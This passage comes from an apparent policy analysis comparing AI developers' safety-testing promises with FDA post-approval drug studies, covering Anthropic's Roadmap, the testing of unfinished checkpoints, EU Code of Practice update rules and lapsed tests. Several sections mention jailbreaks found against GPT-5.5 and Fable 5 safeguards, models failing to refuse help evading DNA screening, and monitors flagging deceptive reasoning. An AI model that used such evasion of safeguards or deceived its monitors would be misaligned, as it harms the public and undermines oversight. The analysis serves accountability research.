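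Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. The threat of a pause also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. They think openly dropping such a promise is better than keeping one the company would not honor, and they value the new reports for covering some models that the public can't use.

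They also see drawbacks to the revision. The old commitment made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and other companies may now treat the revision as permission to weaken their own promises. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Thezvi argues more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, since Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself.

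The critics are right that the new policy puts less pressure on Anthropic to stop. Missing a Roadmap goal brings only some embarrassment, while the old policy carried a severe consequence. But the Roadmap makes postponed work easier to track because anyone can check a goal's date. Under the old policy, outsiders could not have told when the consequence was due because Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined. The table uses Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) to compare outcomes with original deadlines.

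| Goal | Original date | Outcome, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29 |
| Begin ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Two begun by April 2 |
| Work out the parts and costs of a highly secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Marked complete July 8 |
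| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Completed September 30 |
| Checks that models follow Claude's published constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, retired October 19 |

Anthropic met three of the six original dates to within a day. The policy proposals may have been up to a week late, because the archive gives only the date by which the company considered them complete. The secure-environment work finished four and a half months late.

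A seventh goal, an automated system for attacking the company's own safeguards, was due in January 2027 and was completed on October 6. Including it would raise the score to four out of seven but repeat a flaw in the figures on confirmatory trials, by counting work that finished early and leaving out unfinished work with similar deadlines.

The retired goal is the closest of the six to a promise to test models. It called for regular assessments of Claude's behavior and thorough attempts to find flaws in those assessments using deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic reports that it ran the assessments but made fewer attempts to find flaws in them than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. These decisions may be sensible, but in the FDA's terms, Anthropic released itself from the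 unfinished part of the goal.

Anthropic (2026) records each change to the Roadmap with a date and usually a reason. For instance, Anthropic moved the secure-environment deadline ten days before it was due because it wanted the same staff and money for more urgent security work. This explanation is more informative than the vague reasons on the FDA's tracking sheet for studies in children. A policy proposal on outside evaluators is due on December 15, 2026, and three more goals are due in January 2027.

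### Why nobody can calculate a completion rate

The broadest count so far covers Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the findings:

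- 31 releases (3.6%) had such results
- nine (1.1%) had them by launch
- 813 had no safety disclosure at all

In 22 of the 31 cases where these companies published results, they did so after launch. The 3.6% can't be compared with the 35% of drug study requirements from fiscal 2018 that sponsors had fulfilled. It measures disclosure, and the companies may have run tests privately. A company that never promised to publish anything has not broken a promise by withholding results. Many of the models were also probably minor versions that a reasonable policy would not cover, since the companies averaged more than 90 releases each.

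The ledger of Western cases doesn't give a comparable rate either, because only four of its 11 promises had deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic each met one, Anthropic missed another by three days, and OpenAI's risk tiers were still missing in mid-September. The other seven promises can't be counted as late, no matter how long they take.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The FDA starts with every study it has required, including those nobody complains about. An AI developer's promise tends to enter the public record when a journalist or campaigner notices a failure, or when the company announces a success. The record therefore omits promises that companies quietly dropped and many that they kept without publicity, and nobody knows which group is larger.

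Even with a complete list, an auditor would have to decide what counts as one promise. A drug requirement usually concerns one study, while one system card can report dozens of tests. A company that published 29 of the 30 tests it promised for one card could score 97% if the auditor counts each test, or zero if the auditor counts the whole card as one promise.

Anthropic's archive of goals avoids some of these problems because it has original dates and keeps retired goals on the list. But it covers only one company, which grades itself, and most of the goals are not tests of models. It is also too small to give a precise success rate, since three successes out of six are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

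## Checking which version of a model was tested

A system card published on release day can still lack some of the results readers need about the released model, because the developer ran those tests on an earlier version.

### Why developers test unfinished models

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, and many tests take too long to start that late. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and gave outside experts access to a series of snapshots from October to early December (OpenAI, 2024). The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, describes a faster evaluation that still took 18 days from first access to final report.

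Waiting to test the final version would add weeks to every launch. Testing early also lets developers find problems while they can still fix them. But the results come from a model the public will never use, so the developer has to show that they still apply to the released version.

Outside testers sometimes get an older version of a model and little time to test it. METR received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release, according to a copy of METR's note on Longterm Wiki.

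### What can change after a test

The examples below come from the o1 card, the GPT-6 Astra card and SecureBio's report.

| What changes | Results most likely to shift | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Nearly all, including ability and refusals | OpenAI improved how well o1 followed instructions after running its hacking tests |
| Safeguards | Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) | With biological filters off, one variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of a set of dangerous requests, and an updated variant refused all of them |
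| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Refusals, and whose instructions the model follows | Software developers could add their own standing instructions to o1, which they could not do with o1-preview |
| Tools and surrounding software | Long tasks that the model carries out by itself | o1 scored below a public model until METR adapted the software around it |
| Reasoning effort | Hard problems, and how much the model's written reasoning reveals | Monitors generally judged GPT-6 Astra's behavior better when it wrote longer reasoning |

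Identifying the tested version requires knowing its safeguards as well as its checkpoint. The variants that SecureBio tested all shared one checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. Four of them scored between about 59% and 62% on a virology test, counting only the questions they answered. But the variants' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 100% on requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. The results of an ability test can therefore apply to a version with different safeguards, but refusal results may not.

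The target of a test can also differ from the version the public uses. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra attack a web browser, and the attack succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then found that the tested copy lacked some of the public version's protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 and its system card on December 5, 2024. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company could release a model only if its risk, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower in each of four areas. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion and weapons of mass destruction, and low for hacking and acting autonomously.

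The card disclosed in a single sentence that the "o1" in these tests was a "near-final" model. METR evaluated "an earlier checkpoint", and the American and British government institutes tested "a version of the o1 model".

Some of the results looked odd. In hacking contests, the near-final o1 did worse than the older o1-preview. It solved 46% of high-school challenges, 13% of college ones and 13% of professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

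The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argued that OpenAI had released one model and published safety results for a weaker one. He quoted an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon and who wrote that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Roon added that the tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. Mowshowitz also complained that the system card did not cover o1 pro, a more powerful version. He asked OpenAI on December 11 which results described the released models and had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of December 13.

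On December 19, OpenAI (2024) added to the card that it had run its own safety tests, such as those for refusals and jailbreaks, on the released version. The external red teaming (attempts by outsiders to make the model misbehave) and the preparedness tests had used the near-final checkpoint. Between the two versions, the company had improved how the model followed instructions and formats, without changing the base model. It called these improvements incremental and determined that the results from the checkpoint still applied.

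By then the card was out of date again, because OpenAI had released an improved o1 on December 17. A footnote stated that the card did not cover the new version.

### Was the difference incremental?

OpenAI's argument holds up fairly well for the decision to release o1. If better instruction-following had raised the hacking rating from low to medium, the company could still have released the model. Only a high rating would have prevented the release, and Mowshowitz himself wrote that he would be surprised if o1 deserved one.

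The argument is much weaker for the test results themselves. OpenAI had blamed o1's low hacking scores on poor instruction-following, then improved instruction-following before release. By that explanation, the released model should have scored higher. METR's results may have been too low for the same reason. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly, and a model better at following formats might avoid some of those.

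OpenAI could have settled much of this by repeating the hacking challenges on the released version. These are easy to grade, because the model either retrieves a hidden piece of text or doesn't. But the company didn't report repeating them in its explanation two weeks after the release.

Mowshowitz's criticism was too broad in places. He assumed that the refusal tests had used the old checkpoint, an easy mistake to make before OpenAI published the explanation that contradicts it. He also assumed that METR had probably tested the final o1, which the original card contradicts. He was right that OpenAI had communicated badly and had not tested the released model in some of the ways that mattered most.

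The explanation also left a discrepancy. OpenAI wrote that it had tested o1's written reasoning on the released version, but the same card describes a deception test that used about 100,000 artificial prompts and answers from o1-preview. It then reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses" as deceptive, a figure that may therefore describe the previous model.

### What developers have done since

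OpenAI ran more of the tests for its next reasoning model on the final version. The *o3-mini System Card* again names two checkpoints, but OpenAI used the near-final one only for red teaming and for two persuasion tests involving people, and ran everything else on the launched model. This division is sensible, since tests involving people are usually the hardest to repeat at short notice.

Developers also use one model's test results to cover a more powerful setting of the same model. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* concluded that neither model reached the company's "High" level of danger in any category. OpenAI later referred readers to the same card for o3-pro, which uses the same underlying model as o3. For GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI generally relied on the ordinary model's results but promised separate tests where the extra computing power "could materially impact the relevant risks",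 according to the website 4o4-ai.

That is a better rule than never testing the Pro version, though OpenAI still decides when the exception applies. Testing the Pro version could matter because extra computing at the time of use can make a real difference. In METR's work on o1, the adapted software that raised the model's scores let it choose among six options at each step.

Safeguards are harder to check because developers may change them in response to the tests. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked across GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

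The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 went better. SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported four days later that, with the biological filters off, the model rarely refused to help evade DNA screening, whereas earlier models had refused every time. The variants with full safeguards refused throughout. On November 6 OpenAI supplied updated versions intended for launch, and SecureBio repeated the test before the release on November 17. The fix restored a second layer of protection for cases where someone disables or gets around the filters.

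OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI also reported adjusting the model's refusals of high-risk requests after finding weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Readers of the card should therefore check whether each jailbreak score comes from before or after that adjustment.

OpenAI has also begun to treat at least some updates as separate models. When it updated two other models that October, it published a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on jailbreaks, health and alignment. The improved o1 of December 2024 got only a footnote in the existing card.

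Anthropic ran some of Claude Fable 5.1's biological tests on an earlier checkpoint without safeguards, so those tests can't show what the released model will refuse. The UK institute got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro too late to influence its launch.

### How many tasks a repeat test needs

Suppose a near-final model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks and the released version would solve 30%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula gives the number of tasks for each version:

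n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The tasks have to be independent, so running 29 tasks ten times each would not be enough.

Many tests are far smaller. The GPT-6 Astra card includes one with 10 long hacking scenarios, one with 22 attempts to break out of restricted software, and one with 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research. With 41 tasks per version, the tester would have only about an 18% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 30%. If both versions scored about 20%, the true difference could still be as much as 17 percentage points in either direction.

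A small repeat test that finds no difference can't establish that two versions are equivalent. If both truly solve 20% of tasks, a tester would need about 1,100 tasks per version for an 80% chance of showing that they are within five percentage points of each other.

Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose that, out of every 100 tasks, the released version solves 12 that the earlier one failed and fails two that the earlier one solved. The tester would then need about 110 tasks to detect the improvement.

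Small tests are still good at catching large changes. Ten requests would almost certainly distinguish a model that refuses everything from one that refuses 2% of requests, as in SecureBio's case. A developer that changes its safeguards just before launch has little excuse for not repeating at least a few refusal tests.

### How to match results to versions

Readers can do most of this with the system card and a spreadsheet.

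1. Find the version behind each result. Phrases such as "near-final", "snapshot" and "launch candidate" are useful clues. Note which safeguards, tools and reasoning effort the testers used. Check the older models in any comparison too, because OpenAI warns that its figures for them may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.
2. List what changed between that version and the release. "Incremental improvements" is too vague to help, but "better instruction following" suggests which results might move.
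3. Ask for repeats of the tests that the change is most likely to affect, and of those closest to a danger threshold. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 41 research bugs (78%), which OpenAI considered below its High level for AI self-improvement. One more bug would have added 2.4 points, so if the level were 80%, a single bug would have made the difference.
4. Record what the developer still owes, including the test, the version and the date. If it argues that the old results still apply, label the repeat "excused" and write down the argument. If it doesn't identify the version, label that "unknown".

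The table applies these steps to o1.

| Result | Version tested | What to ask OpenAI for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own refusal and jailbreak tests | Released version | Nothing more |
| Deception in written reasoning | Released version or o1-preview, depending on the passage | A correction |
| Hacking challenges | Near-final checkpoint | A repeat on the released version |
| METR's long tasks | An earlier checkpoint | The checkpoint's date and a repeat |
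| American and British government tests | "A version of the o1 model" | The version and the results |
| Improved o1 of December 17 | Not covered | A list of changes and the tests repeated since |

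## Checking whether a promised test survives the next model

A developer that still owes a test on a released model can escape it by releasing another one. Suppose a company promises in January that outsiders will test its new model by May. In March it launches a successor, and its staff, the outside evaluators and the press all turn their attention to the new release. By May nobody is asking about the January promise. The old model has either been withdrawn or is still used by customers who never knew that a test was missing. The promise has lapsed, meaning that the company did not keep it, openly break it or cancel it.

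### How quickly successors arrive

According to the dates in OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released nine flagship models from GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025 to GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. The gaps between these ten releases range from 28 to 113 days, with a median of 75.

Anthropic releases flagships at about the same pace. Its *Release notes* list six, from Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025 to Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Fable 5.2 came out on November 9. The six gaps between releases range from 12 to 84 days, with a median of about 70. Both counts leave out smaller and specialized models, so they depend somewhat on how one defines a flagship.

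The next flagship would have arrived before a test due three months after release in 13 of these 15 cases, and before a test due six months after release in all 15.

Models stay on sale long after news coverage of them ends. The table combines the release dates with OpenAI's listed shutdown dates and the earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Days until the next flagship | Further days on sale to software developers |
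|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 48 | About 90 |
| o3 | 113 | 491 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 393 |
| GPT-5.1 | 28 | 476 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | At least 292 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | At least 296 |

GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026. By then, its successor will have been out for about 80% of the time GPT-5 was on sale.

GPT-4.5 had the opposite problem. OpenAI released it as a research preview, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reported that API access would end in mid-July 2025, less than five months after release. An outside evaluator with a six-month deadline would have lost API access before the deadline arrived.

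A model can stay in use even after its retirement date. Anthropic notes that Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the versions of Claude they operate, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to developers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown.

### How long outside tests take

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days, and an evaluation that quick fits between most launches. A review of written evidence can take longer. METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in May, and Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 in the meantime.

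Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, suggests some typical durations. According to its part on severe risks, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A proper search for outside evaluators could, for example, include a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Once outsiders studying a released model report their findings to the developer, the developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

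These are allowances, and real evaluations may be faster or slower. But they can be set against the 15 gaps, assuming that work starts on release day:

- Testing alone takes 28 calendar days and would have finished before the next flagship in 13 cases.
- Finding an evaluator first brings the total to 56 days, which leaves nine cases.
- Adding the longest normal publication delay brings it to 98 days, which leaves one.

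Most of the delay in this calculation comes from recruiting evaluators and waiting to publish. A developer that signs up evaluators before launch and lets them publish immediately has a good chance of getting a result while the model is still its newest.

### The six-month rule in Measure 7.6

A developer that signs the Code must assess a model fully before putting it on the market and send a report to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. Measure 7.6 sets out when the developer must update that report.

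A developer must update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include a serious incident, a new tool that changes what the model can do, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. The deadline is only "within a reasonable amount of time". But if the developer deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. This is the strictest part of the measure because it doesn't let the developer postpone tests until after release. Under this rule, a footnote like the one OpenAI gave the improved o1 in December 2024 would not have been enough if the improvement had been material.

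The measure also requires an updated report at least every six months on any model "amongst" the developer's most capable. The developer is exempt if any of these is true:

- The model's abilities, tendencies, and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process.

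The second exemption has an obvious justification, since without it a company about to publish a full assessment of a better model would have to stop and write one about the model it is about to replace. But companies now release flagships so often that the exemption would frequently apply. OpenAI was within 30 days of releasing its next flagship on 43% of the days between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic was on 46% of the days between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.2. If six-month deadlines had fallen at random over those periods, the exemption would have removed more than four in ten of them.

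The word "amongst" may matter even more. None of the 15 superseded models was still its developer's newest flagship after six months, so the six-month duty applies to them only if the AI Office reads "amongst" to include models that are one or two launches old. The Code doesn't define how far down a developer's list of models the duty extends.

The exemptions apply only to the six-month updates. If an incident undermines the safety case for an old model, the developer still has to update its report, even if a successor is due the following week. The developer also has to keep monitoring the old model until taking it off the market.

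### A worked example

Suppose a developer puts model A on the market on January 12, 2027, and promises an extra outside test of A's ability to carry out long hacking tasks. The results are to appear in the six-month update, due on July 12. The developer then makes several small improvements to A, none large enough to require an earlier update. Model B is a more capable successor to A.

| What happens | Is the update on A due on July 12? |
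|---|---|
| The developer will launch B on August 3 | No, because B is 22 days away |
| The developer will launch B on August 24 | Yes, because B is 43 days away |
| The developer plans B for August 3 but later delays it to September 21 | Apparently not on July 12, and the Code sets no new date after the delay |
| The developer made no changes to A after January | No, whatever happens to B |
| The developer launched B in March and another model in June | Only if A still counts as one of its most capable models |
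| A serious incident on July 5 undermines the safety case for A | An update is due within a reasonable time, whatever happens to B |

In the first row, the developer can drop the hacking test on A along with the update. B's report must include a full assessment of B, with all relevant test results, the versions going on sale, and how B differs from the developer's other models. It can reuse any part of A's assessment that is still appropriate. The developer may also write one report for both models if readers could not understand one assessment without the other.

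B's report will therefore probably include A as a comparison. But Measure 7.6 doesn't require the developer to finish the hacking test on A, even if A stays on sale for another year. The public may not notice the omission, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the developer publishes at most a summary.

### What the FDA does with a study it no longer needs

Drug studies can also become pointless before anyone finishes them. Of the 172 required studies (PMRs) for conventional drugs that the FDA closed in fiscal 2024, 52 (30%) ended because the study was no longer feasible or the drug had left the market. For biological products the figure was 10 of 65 (15%).

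As with those 52 studies, nobody will get the answer from a lapsed AI test. But a drug sponsor stays bound until the FDA releases it in writing, and the release appears in the yearly count. An AI developer can drop a test on its own and leave no record of the decision, simply by not mentioning the test again.

When a company takes a drug off the market, patients stop taking it, so there is less reason to study it. A superseded AI model is more like an old drug whose maker has launched a better one. As long as patients still take the old drug, the launch doesn't by itself resolve the open question about it. By that standard, a developer could claim release from its promise to test a model once it had retired that model, but not merely because it had launched another.

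### Is it worth testing an old model?

There is a reasonable case for dropping some tests. Qualified evaluators are scarce enough that the Code lets a developer proceed without them if a proper search finds none. A team that spends 28 days testing a model that has already been replaced uses nearly 40% of the usual time before the next launch. The newer model can probably do more harm, and findings about it can still influence how the developer releases it.

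Testing the newer model can also partly answer the question about the old one. If B fails every hacking task, A would probably have failed them too. Similarly, the Code lets a developer do less work on a model that scores no higher than one it has already assessed, provided there is no other reason to think the risk is greater. But if B completes half the tasks, we can't tell whether A would complete 40% of them or none. The inference also doesn't work for safeguards, because B may refuse dangerous requests that A would answer.

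The main argument against letting tests lapse is that people keep using old models. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and it kept Opus 4.1 available for more than eight months after launching Opus 4.5. Businesses that have built software around a model have good reason to stay with it until they have to switch.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are a harder case because downloaded copies keep working after the developer stops offering the model, which is when the Code's monitoring duty ends. A late test is less useful than an early one, but it can still help because a developer that learns of a danger can warn the people who use those copies.

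Skipping a test also leaves a gap in the record. If B solves 30% of a set of tasks and nobody tested A, readers can't tell whether ability has jumped or stayed level. Some safety rules depend on that comparison. One way for a developer to reach the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) involves AI progress at double the expected rate and double the fastest rate previously sustained over at least three generations of models. The Code also asks developers to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk, which is hard when test results are missing.

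A postponed test is harder to run after the model is retired. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers then lose access to the model for comparative studies. The company has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Later testing is therefore still possible, but outsiders would need Anthropic to run the old model for them.

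Moving a test of dangerous abilities to the next model seems reasonable if the developer does so openly and promptly. It is much harder to justify dropping a test of safeguards on a model that people still use, or any important test of an open-weight model.

### Carrying the obligation forward

A test finished before launch can't lapse. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking ability might reach the company's Critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For tests that come later, the most useful protection is to set the deadline as a calendar date and make the company responsible for meeting it.

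A promise to test "the current model within 90 days of its release" may never lead to a test. If a company releases a new flagship every 75 days, each model is replaced before its test is due, and a new 90-day period begins. A promise to publish results by May 1 on whichever model is newest at that time doesn't have this flaw.

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports come close to this design because their schedule doesn't depend on launches. Each report must cover every model that is publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication, so an old model stays covered for as long as Anthropic offers it to the public. However, the policy lets Anthropic analyze similar models together, and the required contents don't include tests that Anthropic promised elsewhere and never ran. Outside review is required only in some cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers models past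 the threshold for automated research.

The Code also lets a developer do less testing on a model that resembles one that has already passed. If the model that passed later stops qualifying as a safe comparison, the developer has six months to find another or complete all the work it skipped. The same rule would suit a developer that uses a successor's results in place of a missing test on an older model.

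What the developer should still owe depends on what has happened to the old model:

| State of the old model | What the developer should owe |
|---|---|
| Still on sale, and nobody has run the test on either model | The original test by the original date, or the same test on the successor by that date with a written reason for the switch |
| Still on sale, and the successor has shown too little ability to be dangerous | A written argument that the result covers the old model, and any outstanding tests of its safeguards |
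| Retired by the developer but still available through a cloud company | The same as for a model still on sale |
| Retired everywhere, with the weights preserved | The test on the successor, and access to the old model for evaluators who need a comparison |
| Open-weight | The original test, however many successors follow |

When a test moves to a successor model, the record should mark the old entry "replaced" and keep the original due date, so that a late test doesn't get a new deadline, as a replaced drug study can. The entry should also show how many times the test has moved. A test that has moved across three flagship models in eight months is overdue, even if none of them was on sale long enough to miss a deadline.

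## Forecasting AI promises from the drug record

Forecasters can use the drug record for a starting estimate of how often AI developers run the tests they have promised, since nobody can yet calculate that rate. They can pick the drug figure that best fits the promise, adjust it for differences between AI tests and drug studies, and check the result against the few AI cases on record.

### Choosing a starting figure

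| AI promise | Closest drug studies | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| A test that a law requires | Required studies from fiscal 2018 | 35% fulfilled and 24% delayed after six to seven years |
| A test the developer has offered to run | Voluntary commitments from fiscal 2018 | 69% fulfilled and 10% delayed |
| A test already under way at release | Cancer trials under way at approval | Median of 2.78 years to full approval, against 5.59 for the others |
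| A test with an extendable date | Studies in children | 24% finished by the original date, 55% by the end of 2024 |

The 69% fulfillment rate for voluntary drug study commitments is too high a forecast for AI promises, even though most of those are also voluntary. Companies may volunteer for easier studies, and they had six or seven years to finish the ones behind that figure. For newer commitments, the FDA reports that sponsors had fulfilled 38% of those set in fiscal 2021 and 9% of those set in fiscal 2023, about the same as the 8% for required studies from that year.

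Delays in drug studies and AI tests should be compared as multiples of the planned duration, not in years. A three-year drug study that takes six years has taken twice as long as planned, and the equivalent for a three-month AI test is six months.

For a promise with a date, the better starting point is how often drug sponsors met their original deadlines. They met them for 46 of 100 confirmatory trials and 54 of 222 studies in children, or 31% overall. That gives odds of about 0.45 to 1 (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The law required all of these studies, and no comparable figure exists for voluntary ones.

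Promised work that has already begun deserves better odds of being finished. Among cancer drugs that eventually won full approval, Tibau and colleagues found that three-quarters of those with a trial under way when first approved won it within 4.16 years, compared with fewer than half of the others. The odds of having finished by then were therefore at least three times as high for drugs whose trials were already under way.

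### Adjusting for the differences

An AI test takes days or months, so there is less time than in a drug study for staff to quit or for a rival product to make the question obsolete. It also needs no patients, so developers can't use the excuse that drug sponsors give most often. Some AI tests need biologists or hackers, but hiring a few dozen experts is far easier than recruiting 1,700 pregnant women for a drug study. Both differences should make AI tests more likely to finish on time, unless developers set very short deadlines.

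Outsiders can also run many AI tests themselves if they have access to the model. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Outside testing improves the public's chance of getting an answer, but not the chance that the developer will deliver its own.

Other differences make AI developers less likely to complete the tests they promise. AI promises have no public register, and developers often release their next flagship model before the test is due. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that a drug stays the same while AI systems keep changing, which makes a late result less useful and gives the developer a reason to skip the test.

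The institute also notes that drug companies have reason to stay on good terms with the FDA because they must return to it with their next product. This pressure is weaker than it sounds, since the maker of eteplirsen won three more approvals while its required trial was late. AI developers have faced even less of this pressure. That may be changing, because Anthropic promised in June to give the government early access to its most advanced models.

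The table turns these points into multipliers for the odds of delivering on time. They are judgements, not measurements.

| Difference | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|
| The work is short and needs no patients | 4 |
| No public register or regular report | 0.7 |
| A successor will arrive before the deadline | 0.5 |
| The test is already under way at release | 2 |

The last multiplier is 2 instead of 3 because early starters may also have had better drugs and better-organized companies. Voluntary promises get no multiplier because voluntary drug studies did better than required ones for reasons that may not apply to AI.

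Suppose a developer names a date, has not begun the test, and plans no new flagship before the deadline. The odds of delivering on time are 0.45 × 4 × 0.7, or 1.26 to 1, which is a 56% chance. If a new flagship will arrive first, the chance falls to 39%. If no new flagship is planned and the test has already begun, it rises to 72%.

The AI record is too limited to confirm these numbers, but it is consistent with them. Of the ten dated promises described earlier (four from the list of developers' promises and six of Anthropic's safety goals), developers met five on time or within a day. Anthropic made eight of the ten promises, and most of its six safety goals were not tests of models.

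### What a bad result would cost

A developer that sells a model before testing it has much the same incentives as a drug company with accelerated approval, and it may avoid the test altogether if a successor model arrives.

As an invented example, suppose a model earns $300 million a month in profit and its successor is due in 75 days. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that testing would give a reassuring result, which would raise profit by 1%. Its expected gain from testing promptly is 0.9 × $3 million × 2.5 months, or $6.75 million. The expected loss depends on what would follow a bad result.

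| Consequence of a bad result | Expected loss from testing | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter filter that costs 5% of profit | $3.75m | Yes |
| 18 days offline | $18m | No |
| Offline until the successor arrives | $75m | No |

A government that reacts harshly to bad results but ignores missing ones gives developers a reason not to test. Outside testers weaken that reason, because skipping the test doesn't protect a developer if someone else will find the same problem. In the 18-day case, a developer does better by testing once the chance that outsiders will find the problem exceeds about 62%.

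A shutdown could cost much more than the lost profit. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and that the company had filed to list its shares. Bove thought the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models could hinder the listing. A 1% fall in that valuation would be $9.65 billion, far more than any figure in the table. But a company about to list its shares also has more to lose if investors learn that it avoided a test.

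Competition mostly makes matters worse. Customers can move to a rival while a model is offline and may not come back, and a developer that delays a launch to finish testing gives its rivals a head start. But competition can also spread good practice. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has promised a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. They count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. If one leading developer regularly published its postponed tests promptly, customers might start asking the others for theirs, though there is no evidence yet that they would.

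### How fast a model can come off the market

The drug record is a very poor guide to the withdrawal of AI models, so withdrawal needs a separate forecast. The FDA took 30 months to remove Makena after proposing to do so, whereas Anthropic switched off two models in about five hours.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown at 10:29 that evening.

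The government let some American organizations have Mythos back on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and government researchers tested it (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Like a drug company before approval, Anthropic could not sell the models during this work, and it finished in under three weeks.

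The government acted quickly, but its order gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had to comply without first getting a hearing. The company later examined the report behind the order and found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. But if it is right, the government took a product from "hundreds of millions of people" over an ability that was already widely available, and a slower procedure like the FDA's might have caught the mistake.

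The June case is good evidence that the government can get a hosted model switched off. But a reported flaw prompted the order, so the case is not evidence that anyone will do this over a late test, or that developers will act on their own. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

None of this works for open-weight models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends compelling sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, to restrict or retire dangerous models. That would stop new downloads from those sites but not affect existing copies.

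### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

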